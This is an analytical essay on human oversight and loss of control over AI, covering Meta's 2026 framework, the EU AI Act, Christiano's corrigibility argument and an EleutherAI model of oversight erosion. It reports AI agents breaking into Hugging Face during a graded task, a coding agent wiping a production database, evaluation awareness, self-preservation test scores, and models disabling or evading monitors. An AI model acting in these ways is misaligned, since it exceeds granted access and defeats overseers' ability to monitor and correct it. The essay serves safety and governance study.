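This suggests that how much overseers need to know depends on how many different decisions they may have to make. A mathematician who only accepts or rejects a proof can rely on Lean's verdict. OpenAI's responders in July might have needed to stop a test, repair a server, cancel passwords or warn another company, so they had to know much more to choose correctly. Chin and colleagues' rule that whoever decides must be able to predict an intervention's effects is sensible, though the original theorem does not prove it. A mathematician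 who rejects a proof satisfies the rule easily, because nothing happens as a result.

### Requisite variety

Ashby's law of requisite variety, from the 1950s, concerns the number of different responses a regulator has. For example, suppose a dial has six positions, numbered 0 to 5, with 0 following 5, and should stay at 0. A disturbance turns it forward by zero to five notches. An operator sees where it stopped and can turn it further forward.

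If the operator can turn the dial by 0, 2 or 4 notches, they can return it to 0 from positions 2 and 4, but from 1, 3 and 5 they can do no better than position 1, so the dial ends at either 0 or 1. In general, the number of different outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses.

| Turns the operator can make | Fewest possible final positions |
|---|---|
| 0 only | 6 |
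| 0 or 3 | 3 |
| 0, 2 or 4 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 | 1 |

The operator in the second row cannot keep the dial at 0, even with perfect information, because they have too few responses.

The law in this form doesn't rule out control by checking, even though a 57-page proof can go wrong in countless ways and a mathematician can only accept or reject it. The law assumes that, for any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Rejection breaks that assumption because it has the same outcome for every faulty proof, which is kept out of accepted mathematics. On the dial, rejection corresponds to a reset button that returns the pointer to 0 from any position.

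A reset works only while the earlier state can still be restored. Once an exchange has completed a harmful share trade, rejecting the trade does not undo it, and each such trade may need a different remedy.

### When checking can replace understanding

To control an AI system with little understanding of its work, people need a full specification of what they want, a checker they can trust to apply it, and a way to keep the system's output from taking effect until the check is complete.

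| Work | Specification | Checker | Do the effects wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | Complete, if people have read the statement, definitions and axioms | Lean, which covers every case | Yes |
| Translating a program | The old program's behaviour | Tests of many cases | Until release |
| Adding a new feature | Usually incomplete | Tests of the cases someone foresaw | Until release |
| Closing dormant bank accounts | Possible, with a precise definition of "dormant" | Comparison with current records | Only if the bank delays the payouts |
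| Trading shares | Limits, but no full description of a good trade | Automatic limits | No, once a trade is complete |
| Advising a patient | Incomplete | Often only the patient's later health | No, once the patient acts on the advice |

The bank from the first example could have met all three conditions without improving its agent or understanding it better. It could have defined a dormant account as one with no transactions for a year, had a simple program compare each proposed closure with that day's records, and paid out nothing until the account passed this check. The program would then have rejected the thousands of mistaken closures based on the three-month-old list.

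Much other work fails the first condition. Nobody can write down in advance everything that makes a good treatment plan, a fair settlement or a worthwhile research project, so a checker can cover only part of it. Someone who understands the subject has to judge the rest.

The second condition rules out many checks that only look independent. Copies of the model that wrote Bun's new code also reviewed it, but neither they nor the tests caught the 19 faults.

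The third condition covers the process as well as the product, because an AI system can do damage before anyone checks its work. About two minutes into the main translation of Bun, copies of Claude began to interfere with one another's unsaved work, and test runs later crashed the machine several times. Sumner restricted which commands the agents could use and how much of the machine the tests could take up. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were also working on a task with an automatic grader, and they did their damage before it graded their answers. Even a perfect grader would not have protected Hugging Face, because it would have checked only the answers.

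## Meta's 2026 framework and the EU AI Act: what the rules count as control

When no automatic check is good enough, people have to oversee an AI system themselves. Companies and lawmakers have begun to write down what that requires. Under the policy for its most capable models, Meta mainly tests what the models can do. The European Union's AI Act sets duties for the organisations and people who supervise a system.

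### Meta's definition

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* has covered loss of control since version 2, dated 7 April 2026. Meta defines this as a situation in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down AI systems that could have a significant impact on the world, and have no feasible way to recover that power. The definition does not specify a cause, so an aligned system that nobody could stop would meet it. The bank's agent would not meet it, and neither would the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, because people eventually stopped them.

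Meta argues that many routes to catastrophe involve the failure of the same few means of control, and it tracks two such failures rather than trying to list the catastrophes that could follow. The company could lose the ability to evaluate a system's safety before deployment, or the ability to monitor its behaviour in operation. Both failures concern what people can find out about a system, whereas the definition concerns what they can do to it.

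Meta treats lost control as dangerous in itself, even though a system that nobody can stop does no harm as long as it behaves well. Its reason, given in a footnote, is that such a system would sooner or later stop performing as intended. That covers breakdowns as well as misalignment, but not a system that performs as intended on bad information, as the bank's agent did with its three-month-old list.

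### Where misalignment enters

Meta describes two threat scenarios for each failure and lists capabilities that a model would need to bring them about.

| Failure | Threat scenario | Does it need a misaligned model? |
|---|---|---|
| No reliable evaluation before deployment | New capabilities and behaviours emerge faster than the company can evaluate them. | No |
| No reliable evaluation before deployment | Performance in tests consistently fails to predict behaviour in use. | Not as worded, but the listed capabilities all concern models that adapt to tests. |
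| No reliable monitoring in operation | The AI disables or corrupts monitors to accomplish its objectives. | Yes |
| No reliable monitoring in operation | The AI adapts its behaviour to evade monitors and accomplish its objectives. | Yes |

In the first scenario, a company develops models faster than it can evaluate them, and a perfectly aligned model could cause this by being very good at research. Suppose a company can evaluate six new versions of its models a year but produces eight, so its backlog grows by two a year. If AI doubles the output to 16, the backlog grows by ten a year, five times as fast.

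Meta's tests for this scenario measure what models can do and how fast AI is progressing, but not Meta's capacity to evaluate its models. The first stage includes checking whether a model can consistently complete software tasks that would take a professional at least two hours. If it can, Meta examines whether the model can do the research of a senior engineer at the company, or whether AI progress is accelerating substantially. One sign of acceleration would be models reaching the top of new benchmarks within six months of publication, in several fields and on at least two recent benchmarks in each.

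As worded, the second scenario could have many ordinary causes. For example, a ten-step test is a poor guide to a 200-step job, even if the model performs as well as it can in both. But the capabilities Meta lists are recognising a test and selectively changing behaviour to satisfy the developers. A model that could do neither would not reach the second stage on this count, however badly its tests predicted its behaviour in use. Elsewhere, Meta partly makes up for this by working to make its test environments realistic and promising to disclose known reasons why test results might not carry over to real use, including changes in training that obscure a model's reasoning.

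In the two monitoring scenarios, the system acts against its monitors to accomplish its own objectives. The first-stage test gives a model a main task and a conflicting side task and checks whether it can do both well. This is a sensible test for a model that might hide what it is doing, but it does not detect monitors that staff have not switched on, alerts that nobody reads, or written reasoning that has become less informative. OpenAI's agents did not need to evade a reasoning monitor in July because OpenAI was not running one in those tests. Meta plans research on keeping models monitorable as they become more capable, but neither scenario covers a model that becomes harder to monitor without trying to.

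### The gradual losses Meta leaves for later

Meta includes a risk in the framework only if it meets four criteria. Meta must be able to trace a causal path to the outcome and simulate part of it. The outcome must be catastrophic. People must be unable to bring it about in the same way without general-purpose AI. The harm must also be immediate or have no feasible remedy. Meta leaves catastrophic harms that develop gradually, or that people can partly repair, to other safety processes.

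Because of the "or" in the last criterion, a slow loss of control could still qualify if it ended beyond remedy, but not if it was partly reparable. If the Polish doctors did become worse at finding growths, the change took months and may have been reversible. The third criterion is also awkward for functional loss of control, which people suffered long before general-purpose AI, as Knight Capital did through an old function and a missed server.

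In a section on "emerging" outcomes, Meta describes something very close to functional loss of control. It calls this "loss of human oversight capacity", in which operators cannot effectively understand, review or override AI decisions. Meta gives three causes, none of which requires a hostile model: AI becomes deeply integrated into an organisation's work, it produces more than people can supervise, and long dependence on it erodes their skills. Meta adds that effective intervention "may inadvertently become infeasible when these systems malfunction".

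Meta sets no threshold for this outcome because it considers the methods for evaluating it too immature. It expects to need new ones, including analysis of how its own staff use AI. The decision is defensible, since nobody could tell whether a threshold had been crossed without a way to measure it. But some of the relevant quantities are easy to record, such as the time from an alert to an intervention, which Carlucci and colleagues recommend tracking. Meta also calls its threat modelling for loss of control as a whole "nascent", yet it set thresholds for the other scenarios.

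Under the first version of the framework, Meta would stop development if a risk reached the "critical" threshold. Version 2 allows development to continue if safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

### How Meta applied the test to Muse Spark

Three weeks after version 2, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rated a new model's loss-of-control risk "moderate or lower", the lowest of three levels. Meta judged that Muse Spark was not good enough at research to accelerate AI development beyond the company's ability to evaluate it. The model struggled to pursue a hidden objective alongside its main task. Meta also found too little evidence to conclude that it deliberately underperformed in tests of dangerous capabilities.

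In independent tests of the model, Apollo Research found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen in any model. Meta then found that this awareness affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or the decision to release. Meta acknowledges that a sophisticated enough model could make the whole set of results look credible, and that behavioural tests cannot rule this out.

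Muse Spark scored 47.7% on a test of agentic misalignment, which measures behaviour such as self-preservation. That is close to 50%, which Meta's framework gives as an example of the highest acceptable score for models that reach certain capabilities. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero. Meta called Muse Spark's behaviour acceptable but worth monitoring.

In its summary, Meta justifies the rating only by what Muse Spark can do or tends to do. The summary mentions a "gradual erosion of human control", but only as something a model's drive to preserve itself or pursue goals could make possible. It contains no figures for how quickly Meta's staff respond to alerts or how many errors they catch.

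### Which systems Article 14 covers, and when

The AI Act's main rule on human oversight, Article 14, applies to two groups of "high-risk" AI systems. The technology-law society SCL explains in *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* that one group is systems used in certain areas, including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, migration, asylum and border control. The other is AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys. The bank's agent and most coding agents would probably fall outside both groups.

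Article 14 does not yet apply. The first group's rules were due in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. This amending law, which took effect on 27 July according to the law firm Cooley, cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second.

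### Article 14, clause by clause

The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks that arise when people use a system as its provider intended. The requirement therefore applies whether or not the system is misaligned. The provider builds the oversight measures into the system or specifies them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

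Five clauses then set out what the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

The first is to understand the system's capacities and limitations and to monitor its operation in order to detect and address anomalies. In control-loop terms, this covers the process model and the sensor. It does not specify how much of the system's state the sensor must reveal, so an inspector who looked only for a working display might have accepted the bank's screen.

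The second is to remain aware of automation bias. This is a weak requirement, because people can know about a tendency and still follow it. The testers in Anthropic's coding study blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, and reminding them about automation bias would not have reduced the number of requests they had to answer.

The third is to interpret the system's output correctly, taking account of the tools and methods available. The word "available" limits the duty to tools and methods that exist, which makes it realistic but could also weaken it over time. If a new model's written reasoning reveals less than its predecessor's and no other tool makes up for the loss, a provider could argue that the law expects less of overseers.

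The fourth is to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. This is aimed at the empty approvals that worry Manheim and Homewood. Reversing an output only helps while its effects can still be undone. For example, an employer can reinstate a job application that the software rejected only until someone else has taken the job.

The fifth is to intervene in the system's operation or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". Halting in a safe state requires more than an off switch. Stopping the bank's agent would not be enough if the payment system kept carrying out instructions it had already received.

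For remote biometric identification, the EU AI Act also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The second check helps less if both people rely on the same misleading display.

Together, the clauses cover detecting a problem, understanding it, deciding what to do and acting, but they set no limit on how long these steps may take in total. The EU's rules on automated trading, by contrast, require an alert within five seconds. A court could decide that oversight that always comes too late is not "effective", but until one does, providers have to judge for themselves how fast their oversight must be.

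The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. The duty to provide support could help an overloaded reviewer more than any warning about bias. But the article does not require deployers to check whether overseers keep their competence, so a hospital could appoint an excellent doctor and never notice if the doctor's skills declined.

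The July amendments also relaxed a more general duty on providers and deployers of AI, who previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy and now have to take measures to support its development. The European Parliament and Council reasoned that a strict obligation did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular.

### Whether duties of oversight work

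Nobody can yet measure what Article 14 achieves, because no one has had to comply with it. Legal researchers doubt it will be easy to enforce. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there is still no clear standard for when oversight is effective, when overseers recognise automation bias, or when they understand a system's limitations well enough. Testing compliance will also be complex.

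*Automation bias in the AI Act* points out that the Act makes providers responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, but that this focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes. A provider that puts a warning in the manual still cannot easily stop a deployer from giving one person the work of five.

The automation-bias trial in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports the concern about design, since people were less likely to correct the AI when doing so took extra effort. Making it as easy to override the AI as to accept its output may therefore do more good than only explaining the bias. Article 14 gives some support to this approach, because it requires suitable interface tools as well as awareness of the bias.

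In 2022, the researcher Ben Green proposed a more radical shift, from oversight by individuals to oversight by institutions. An organisation would have to justify and evaluate an AI system before adopting it, and a democratic body would have to approve the decision. That would prevent some unsuitable uses, but someone would still have to notice when an approved system went wrong.

### The EU's code for the most advanced models

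A separate part of the AI Act covers general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for the most advanced of these models since 2 August 2026, and most of their providers have signed a code of practice on how to meet their obligations. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists loss of control among four risks that providers must always assess under the code.

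The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the code's chapter on these risks, defines loss of control as the risk of people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Unlike Meta's definition, this does not require the loss to be permanent. The chapter lists things from which the risk may emerge, such as misalignment, deception, self-improvement and power-seeking. All of them concern the AI, though the word "may" leaves the list open. The chapter's separate list of general sources of risk includes the level of human oversight and a lack of explainability or transparency. A provider could therefore use the code as a basis for assessing functional loss of control, but the examples in the definition focus on misbehaving models.

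The code's testing requirements are broader than Meta's scenarios. The code requires evaluations to have "external validity", meaning that their results are a usable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Providers can demonstrate this by documenting how the test environment differs from the real one. The requirement applies whether a test misleads because the model recognised it or because the tasks were too short.

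### Apollo Research's three degrees

The word "reliably" makes the EU definition very broad. Apollo Research's *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) points out that a literal reading would include a coding agent that wiped a company's production database after being told not to change anything. It argues against that reading because the code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market.

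Their own three degrees come from a review of 130 works, in which they found 40 scenarios of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic cost.

| Degree | Boundary | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Costs less than about $1.4 billion and is fairly easy to contain | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain | 8 |
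| Strict loss of control | Is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction | 4 |

The $1.4 billion figure is a US government threshold for a national-level event, adjusted for inflation. Stix and colleagues reserve the term "loss of control" for the two higher degrees. By that standard, Knight Capital's $460 million loss, about a third of the threshold, would be a deviation. The bank's mistake would reach the threshold only if it cost an average of $58,000 for each of the 24,000 accounts. A regulator who looked only at events above the threshold would miss the cases that are easiest to learn from, although Stix and colleagues suggest that some deviations may be early warnings of worse events.

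The degrees are meant to combine severity with persistence, or how hard the harm is to interrupt. But Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both, so each scenario's severity and persistence scores are identical. The graph therefore does not show the difference between a costly accident that ends in 45 minutes and a less costly one that nobody can stop. That distinction is essential for functional loss of control, and they list it as a subject for further research.

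The playbook's most useful idea for aligned systems is "pure malfunction", in which an AI system stops working as intended without being misaligned. The playbook treats this as a trigger for loss of control rather than a fourth degree of it. In one example, users asked early GPT models about the rare string "SolidGoldMagikarp", and the models explained the word "distribute" instead. Stix and colleagues reject the view that alignment is sufficient for control, because they argue that such faults could still occur even if researchers solved alignment completely, and that nobody could prove their absence in advance.

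They also claim that loss of control is implausible without some malfunction, whether misalignment or a pure malfunction. This is harder to accept, because Barrett and colleagues showed how a system can reach a dangerous state when every AI component works as trained, and the bank's agent closed exactly the accounts on its list. Calling the bank's whole arrangement of agent, list and screen a malfunctioning system would not identify a fault in the AI.

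The playbook's practical advice does not depend on this claim. It recommends deciding whether a use is high-stakes, giving the system only the access and permissions its task requires, and weighing the benefit of each permission against the oversight people give up. A cap on account closures would fit that advice and would work regardless of what caused the failure.

The four texts differ most in what they ask people to keep measuring.

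| Text | What people need to know | What they need to be able to do | What they need to measure over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's framework | Whether a model could outpace evaluation, adapt to tests, or disable or evade monitors | Direct, modify, contain and shut down AI systems | Models' capabilities and tendencies, and the pace of AI progress. Measures of overseers' capacity are still to come. |
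| Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act | The system's limits, the meaning of its output, and their own tendency to over-rely on it | Disregard, override or reverse the output, and stop the system safely | The system's operation, with logs kept for at least six months. No measure of overseers' speed or skill. |
| *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* | The model's systemic risks and their sources, which can include weak oversight and poor explainability | Reliably direct, modify and shut down the model | The model's risks, from its release until its retirement |
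| Playbook by Stix and colleagues (advice only) | Whether a use is high-stakes, and how failures could spread to other systems | Limit access and permissions, and carry out an emergency plan | Whether the risk has changed, at set intervals and whenever circumstances change |

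## Would an aligned model keep its overseers informed?

Meta's framework and the AI Act leave it to people to find out what a system is doing. An aligned model could do much of that work for them. It would explain its plans, tell its overseers anything they would want to know, and slow down when they fell behind. If they lost control anyway and never regained it, a critic could say that the model had not been aligned, and that functional loss of control is just misalignment.

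The case of the bank's agent seems to support the critic. A conscientious employee with a list of dormant accounts would have asked how old the list was, and would not have closed 400 accounts a minute without giving anyone a chance to check them.

### Christiano's case for corrigible AI

*Corrigibility* (2017), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, makes the best case for expecting an aligned model to keep its overseers informed. A corrigible system accepts correction. Researchers often use the word narrowly, for a system that lets people switch it off, but Christiano used it broadly, for one that helps people find out whether they built the right system, correct their mistakes, "remain informed" about its behaviour and keep effective control of their resources.

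Christiano did not think this would require a special mechanism. An "act-based" agent chooses each action according to what its overseer wants in the short term. Overseers want to be able to switch the agent off and don't want it to mislead them, so an agent that serves their wishes will respect these wishes too. It needs only a rough idea of what people want. If the agent considers an action precisely because it would deceive the overseer, it can easily predict that the overseer would object, and smarter agents should be better at predicting this.

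An agent that shares people's long-term values is more fragile if it accepts correction only to promote those values. Once its idea of the good differs slightly from theirs, it has a reason to resist correction.

Corrigibility might also repair itself. An agent that slightly misunderstands its overseer's wishes still knows that the overseer would want the misunderstanding corrected, so it helps correct it. It also builds successors to serve the overseer's actual wishes, not its own mistaken version of them. Christiano compared this to walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of on a balance beam. For example, if each new version adds three units of error, the total reaches 60 units after 20 versions without correction. If each version also removes half of the error it inherits, the total never exceeds six.

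Christiano conceded that an AI has to learn corrigibility, and that what it learns may fail in situations unlike its training. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had warned that a system could seem corrigible while it was less capable than people but later behave in unforeseen ways. Christiano disagreed, partly because he expected corrigibility to shape how the system reasons rather than be a rule it might later reconsider.

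How much this proves depends on what "aligned" includes. In a narrow sense, an aligned model does the task its users intended, as the bank's agent did. In a broad sense, it must also try to keep users informed and able to intervene, because they intend that too. The broad sense is reasonable, and it makes it harder to argue that people can lose control of an aligned model. A still stronger definition would call a model aligned only if its overseers actually keep control. The critic would then be right by definition, but people would have to establish that they had control before they could call the model aligned.

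### Honest reports and limited attention

Even if a model is honest, people can read only so much of what it reports. Suppose an insurer's agents make 10,000 decisions a day and pick out the 1% that a person ought to see. At five minutes each, those 100 reports take one person a full workday to read. If the agents' work grows tenfold, the insurer needs ten readers. If it keeps only one, the agents will choose which 100 of the 1,000 important decisions that person sees, and nobody will see the other 900.

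If no one has had time to read its reports, a broadly aligned model could hold back its work until someone has, or ask the insurer for more readers. Limited attention therefore doesn't defeat the objection by itself, provided the insurer accepts the delay.

Waiting works less well when many agents share the same overseers. If 50 agents each send a supervisor ten sensible warnings a day, the supervisor gets 500. No agent has access to the total, so each may treat its own ten as a small number. Aligning each agent separately does not coordinate them, so someone has to. An agent also can't warn anyone about a problem it doesn't detect, such as an old list with no date on it.

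### Skills and staff that a model cannot restore

Suppose a company lays off 30 of its 40 reviewers, and training a replacement takes two years. A model that reports the shortage the next morning has done what an aligned model should, but the company will still have too few reviewers for two years.

A broadly aligned model would have warned the company before it made the cuts. It could also teach the remaining staff, much as a few programmers in Shen and Tamkin's trial had the assistant explain the code it had written.

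Some of the loss can happen before there is a model to give a warning. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which companies and workers stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace. A student might avoid training as a radiologist because AI may do the job in ten years. If enough students do the same, hospitals will run short of people who can check the AI, even if it is perfectly aligned. This reply therefore holds under the broad definition, but only until people rebuild the missing skills, if they choose to do so.

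### Operators who prefer speed

People may not want the explanations. Christiano claimed that an act-based agent will be robustly corrigible "if we want it to be", but a manager might instead tell it to work faster and stop sending reports. An agent that serves the manager's short-term wishes will do so.

The agent could refuse, but then it would be overriding the manager who is supposed to control it, based on its own view of what the manager would want after longer reflection. That brings back the danger Christiano hoped to avoid, because a small mistake about those wishes would lead the agent to work against the manager.

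As a compromise, the agent could explain the risk once, ask the manager to confirm, keep a full record and make it easy to turn the reports back on. These steps would help a manager who had not thought about the consequences, but would do less for one who understood the risk and had a deadline. Many users of Anthropic's coding agent have already given up approval checks that slowed them down.

Competition adds to the pressure. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose business to those that don't. If careful review makes a job take five days instead of one, a company may drop it even though its managers would prefer that every company kept it. Of the replies about how people behave, this one is the strongest under the broad definition, because the model may have done everything its overseers wanted, including leaving them uninformed.

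### When every system does what its users ask

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a gradual loss of control across a whole society. Machine learning is better at goals that people can measure, such as reducing reported crime, than at the harder goals behind them, such as preventing crime. People can correct the measures for a while, but as the systems grow more complex, this becomes too hard for human reasoning, so people hand it to AI as well. Police systems might eventually lower reported crime by suppressing complaints. Human influence fades, which Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", and there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

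Christiano presents this as something to fear if researchers fail to solve "intent alignment", which means building AI that tries to do what its operators want. It is therefore not a case of losing control to aligned systems. An AI that hid complaints from the police chief would not be aligned in the broad sense. The second half of the essay describes rogue systems that seek influence for themselves.

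Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose most of their influence over the economy, culture and government even if each AI system follows its own instructions, and that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is "not sufficient".

Kulveit and colleagues start from the fact that institutions serve people partly because they need people. Wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of US economic output, and consumer spending about 70%. Companies therefore need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI did most of this work, institutions could do well while ordinary people did badly. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them.

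Protecting people in one area can weaken them in another. If AI replaced most jobs, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would keep their purchasing power but rely on the government for it, and the government would no longer need their taxes.

A defender of the objection could reply that millions of aligned assistants would see this coming, warn their users and help them organise. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend developing AI delegates to represent people's interests and requiring AI output to be understandable. But even with a warning, a country that limited AI to protect its citizens' influence could fall behind one that didn't, so the limits would need international agreement.

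The paper explains how this could happen but does not measure how likely it is. It acknowledges that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it. It does give a good reason to doubt that aligning each system separately would be enough: the systems' users want different things and compete with one another.

### Slowing everyone down

If competition puts whoever stops to check at a disadvantage, one remedy is to slow all the competitors together. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wants AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up.

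Amodei gives two reasons. One is that AI now does much of the work of building better AI, a process that could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". That could happen with aligned models, since people might be unable to keep up. The other is the Hugging Face attack, which Amodei treats as a case of misalignment. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

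The plan has three steps:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they can check safety practices, report incidents and help judge whether models are aligned. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law would otherwise get in the way.
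3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei thinks that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used them to improve alignment. In 2023 he saw little point in a pause, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He outlined principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without effective human limits. He still considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable. He also disclosed a training delay in the essay, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz,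 2026).

An aligned model can offer to wait for review, but a company that gave its reviewers that time would lose business to rivals that did not. A shared speed limit would reduce this loss by requiring rivals to wait too. It would not ensure that anyone used the time well, and it would be hard to enforce across borders.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to go public when Amodei made his proposal. That is a reason to want public authorities, and not only AI companies, to decide how fast AI development should go, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

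### Confirming that a model is aligned

The replies so far accept that the model is aligned. In practice people have to find out, and they need oversight to do it.

Suppose each new version of a model has an independent 2% chance of a serious flaw in its aims. The chance that 20 versions in a row are all sound is 0.98^20, or about 67%, so there is about a 33% chance that at least one is flawed. The chance that a flaw goes uncaught depends on oversight.

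| Share of flaws that oversight catches | Chance of an uncaught flaw in each version | Chance of at least one in 20 versions |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2% | About 4% |
| 30% | 1.4% | About 25% |
| None | 2% | About 33% |

If oversight weakened from 90% to 30%, developers would have to make flaws seven times rarer just to keep the final risk at 4%.

Real versions are not independent, since each one inherits data, methods and sometimes code from the last. If either all 20 shared the same flaw or none had it, the chance of a flaw would be only 2%, but any flaw would affect every version. If Christiano is right about the ravine, a slightly flawed version might help people repair the next one, while a badly flawed version might hinder them.

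In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why testing alone cannot settle this question and breaks the problem into four steps. First, developers ensure that an AI follows instructions in situations where it could not do serious harm. Second, they check that it is not faking good behaviour there. Third, they study how its behaviour carries over to new situations until they can predict what it will do where it could cause a catastrophe. Finally, they give it instructions that rule out rogue behaviour in those situations.

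Nobody can safely test the dangerous situations, so developers have to get them right the first time. Carlsmith calls this "generalization without room for mistakes". The earlier steps depend on accurate evaluation, and the opacity of AI systems makes those steps harder. AISI has found that several kinds of evidence about models are becoming weaker, which would affect the same steps.

This reply holds even under the broadest definition of alignment, because it concerns what people know about the model, not what the model is like. An aligned model that sincerely reports being aligned may give its overseers the same report as a misaligned model that is lying. People therefore can't safely give up oversight on the grounds that the model is aligned, though the reply doesn't prove that they would lose control of a truly aligned model.

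### EleutherAI's model of the oversight race

In the example with 20 versions, the quality of oversight stays fixed. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, has published a mathematical model in which oversight changes as AI takes over more of the work of building AI. David Johnston led the work in 2026.

The model divides that work into two kinds. Cooperative work helps people oversee and correct future systems, and uncooperative work makes this harder. Each kind tends to lead to more of the same in the next generation. In practice, the model counts behaviour as uncooperative if a sufficiently thorough later audit would flag it.

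Time in the model depends on the growth of AI labour instead of the calendar. One unit is however long it takes AI labour to grow about 2.7-fold, and a prime mark (′) means the change per unit. The uncooperative share of AI labour is *u*, the cooperative share is *c* = 1 − *u*, and *h* is human labour relative to AI labour. With EleutherAI's central estimates filled in and the symbols simplified, the equations are:

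| Equation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *u′ = 1.75(U/F − u)* | The uncooperative share moves towards its share of newly produced work. |
| *G = 0.062c + 0.062h + u* | Well-meant work by AI and people accidentally produces some uncooperative work, and existing uncooperative work reproduces itself. |
| *U = (1 − x)G* | Developers intercept a share *x* of this, and the rest gets through. |
| *F = c + h + u − 0.7xG* | Total new work is slightly lower because some fixes, such as blocking an answer, throw work away. |
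| *h′ = −h* | Human labour stays constant, so it shrinks relative to AI labour. |
| *b′ = (c + h)/F − 1.27b − b* | Monitoring finds new problems, and developers fix some of those already known (*b*). |
| *s′ = 1.27b − s* | Fixed problems (*s*) accumulate. |
| *e′ = 1 + 2u/F − e* | Blind spots (*e*) grow with automation itself, and faster when uncooperative AI tries to avoid detection. |
| *x = s/(b + s + e)* | Developers can intercept only the kinds of misbehaviour they have found and fixed. |

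The final *−b*, *−s* and *−e* appear because old knowledge and old blind spots matter less as the amount of AI work grows.

At the start, *u* is 5%, people do five times as much work as AI, and developers intercept 28% of misbehaviour. About 5.1% of new work is uncooperative, so *u* hardly changes. If human labour fell to almost nothing and all else stayed the same, about 8% of new work would be uncooperative, because the self-reproducing part would make up more of the total. *u* would then rise, more AI would work on avoiding detection, and developers would intercept less. In the central case, *u* settles at about 25%. By then, monitoring covers about a third of misbehaviour, down from half at the start.

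Blind spots grow even if no AI hides anything, because larger and faster systems are harder to observe. This part of the model is closest to functional loss of control. Without deliberate evasion in the equations, *u* is still about 18%, so most of the rise does not depend on evasion.

EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high risk. Tripling the effort on monitoring would keep the central case just below that line. When the group varied the uncertain numbers, 35% of the simulated futures stayed below it. Observed misbehaviour gave some warning. The chance of a good outcome rose to 60% if misbehaviour was no higher than today's level at the point when AI labour matched human labour, and fell to 29% if it was higher. But every good future had a bad one that looked almost the same to observers, so a clean record never proves that a system is safe.

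These figures are not forecasts, because EleutherAI has little evidence for several of the most important numbers and holds most of them constant. It also uses all of today's observed misbehaviour as a proxy for the self-reproducing kind, which is probably too pessimistic. If only a tenth of the observed misbehaviour reproduces itself, the uncooperative share ends up at about 1.5%.

The disagreement with Christiano depends partly on how often well-meant work produces uncooperative work by accident. If this never happened, a small uncooperative share in the model would die out as long as developers kept fixing some of it, much as the ravine analogy implies. At the estimated leakage rate of 6.2%, the uncooperative share never dies out. Measuring this rate better would therefore help a great deal in judging whether early mistakes will correct themselves.

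### Whether losing control to an aligned system is bad

Even if people lost control of an aligned system, they might be no worse off. Airline passengers are safer because they don't control the aircraft, and they still choose where to go. As Chin and colleagues point out, people can keep control of an outcome without controlling everything that produces it.

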